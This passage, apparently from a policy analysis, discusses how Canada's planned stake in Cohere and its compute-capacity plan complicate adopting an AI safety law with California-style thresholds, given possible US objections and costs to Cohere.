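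Canada's industrial policy gives cabinet another reason for caution. The budget includes a planned stake in Cohere, which the government expects to help create at least 1,000 jobs by 2030, and a plan to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity. A law with California's thresholds would probably not apply to Cohere for now, but nearly all the companies it covered would be American, so the US government could portray it as discrimination. Lower thresholds that covered Cohere would weaken that complaint but impose costs on a company in which the Canadian government plans to invest.
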